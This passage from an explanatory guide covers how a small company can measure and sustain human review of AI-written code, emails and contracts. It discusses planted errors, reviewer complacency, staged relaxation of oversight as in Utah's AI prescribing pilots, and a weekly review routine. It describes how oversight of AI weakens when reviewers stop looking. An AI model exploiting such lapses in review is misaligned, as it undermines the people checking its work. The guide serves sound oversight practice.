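The log should include rejected drafts, because leaving them out makes the AI look better than it is. Jarmak also warns against counting approvals without recording the corrections. If an engineer corrects the price in every email before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though the AI got every price wrong.

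The last column is the easiest to neglect, because someone has to return to it weeks later. It is also weak evidence for contracts, since a bad clause that matters only in a dispute can still get the entry "nothing by April".

Short reviews can be a sign of a problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the planted error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. If an engineer's reviews become much shorter while every change passes, either the AI has improved or the engineer has stopped looking. Planting an error in a change will help show which has happened.

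Asking reviewers how confident they are adds little. Asking whether they checked more or less thoroughly than usual is slightly better. Sixteen people in the experiment fixed one planted error and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative.

### Why people stop looking

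A better AI is harder to review in one way, because rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. In later experiments, the same group found that people who rarely see a target become quicker to decide that there isn't one, but not less able to tell when there is. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped correct this tendency in the searches that followed.

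Reading a contract is slower and more complicated than searching a picture, so the numbers won't carry over. But the practice sessions suggest that planted errors can keep a reviewer alert as well as measure their performance, if the reviewer sees the answers. Participants in the coding experiment saw their results after the first three tasks, then fixed 51% of the planted errors in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since nobody did the second round without seeing their results first.

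Engineers who study automation have a related term, *complacency*, for the way people monitor a system less as it proves reliable. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

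People check more carefully after a visible failure, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 planted errors when the agent's code had obviously failed in the task just before, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Reviewers can also lose their skill. Jarmak cites a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial control rooms, where automation took over the routine work that had taught operators what normal looked like. An engineer who only approves AI-written invoice code may have the same problem after a year, so it could help to have each engineer write some by hand.

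### Loosening review in stages

If the measurements are good, the company can review less. Utah is trying one way of doing this with an AI that prescribes acne treatments, made by the company Nolla Health. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

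1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The AI can do only limited harm while the review becomes less strict, because it treats only adults, doesn't handle severe acne, and chooses from pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using the permission for services outside its approved proposal, and requires all parties to sign a written approval for any change to that proposal.

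These stages depend on the number of patients, which alone doesn't show that the AI is doing well. A different Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, also measures how often physicians agree with the AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the agreement rate must be above 98% for the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review these requests before the pharmacy receives them. The rate must be above 99% for the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. They then check random samples each month. A high agreement rate doesn't prove that the AI is right, because a physician who sees its decision first may go along with it.

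The software company could use the same pattern for AI-written replies to customers' questions. An engineer reads the first 60 before they go out. If at most one contains an error that matters, the error rate is probably below 8%, and the engineer can read the next 200 on the day they go out, then five a week chosen at random. The company can't do this for contracts, because at two a year it would need 30 years to review 60. Jarmak also keeps permanent human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

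Three events should tighten the review again:

- **A new model or new instructions.** The log describes the old system. The new one may well be better, but its mistakes will be different from those the engineers have learned to expect. The first 60 replies get a full check again.
- **A new kind of task.** An AI that explains the software's settings well has no record on refunds, so replies about refunds start at the first stage.
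- **A missed error.** The company goes back one stage, searches earlier replies for the same mistake, and adds it to the stock of planted errors.

The company should set the number of extra checks in advance. If people stay alert for only a task or so after a failure, a general resolution to be more careful won't last much longer.

### A weekly routine for the five-person company

This routine measures the reviews and takes time in addition to them. The five emails a week replace the monthly reading of 20.

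| When | Task | Who | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After each review | Add a line to the log | The reviewer | 20 minutes in total |
| Monday | Put two errors into a copy of an old code change and submit it for review | First engineer | 15 minutes |
| By Wednesday | Review it among the week's other changes, then see the answers | Second engineer | 30 minutes |
| Thursday | Check five randomly chosen emails against the fact sheet | Third engineer | 25 minutes |
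| Friday | Fill in what went wrong later, and decide which reviews to tighten or loosen | Founder and designer | 15 minutes each |
| Total | | | 2 hours |

The engineers swap roles each week. At $100 an hour, the routine costs $200 a week, so the company shouldn't run the full routine forever. After 20 weeks the engineers will have faced 40 planted errors between them, enough to show whether reading ordinary code changes is worth the time. If it clearly is, the company can cut back to one test a month until something changes.

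Contracts are too rare for a weekly check. Once a year, the founder can pay a second lawyer $600 to review the original AI draft of a contract without seeing the first lawyer's corrections, and then compare the two lawyers' corrections.
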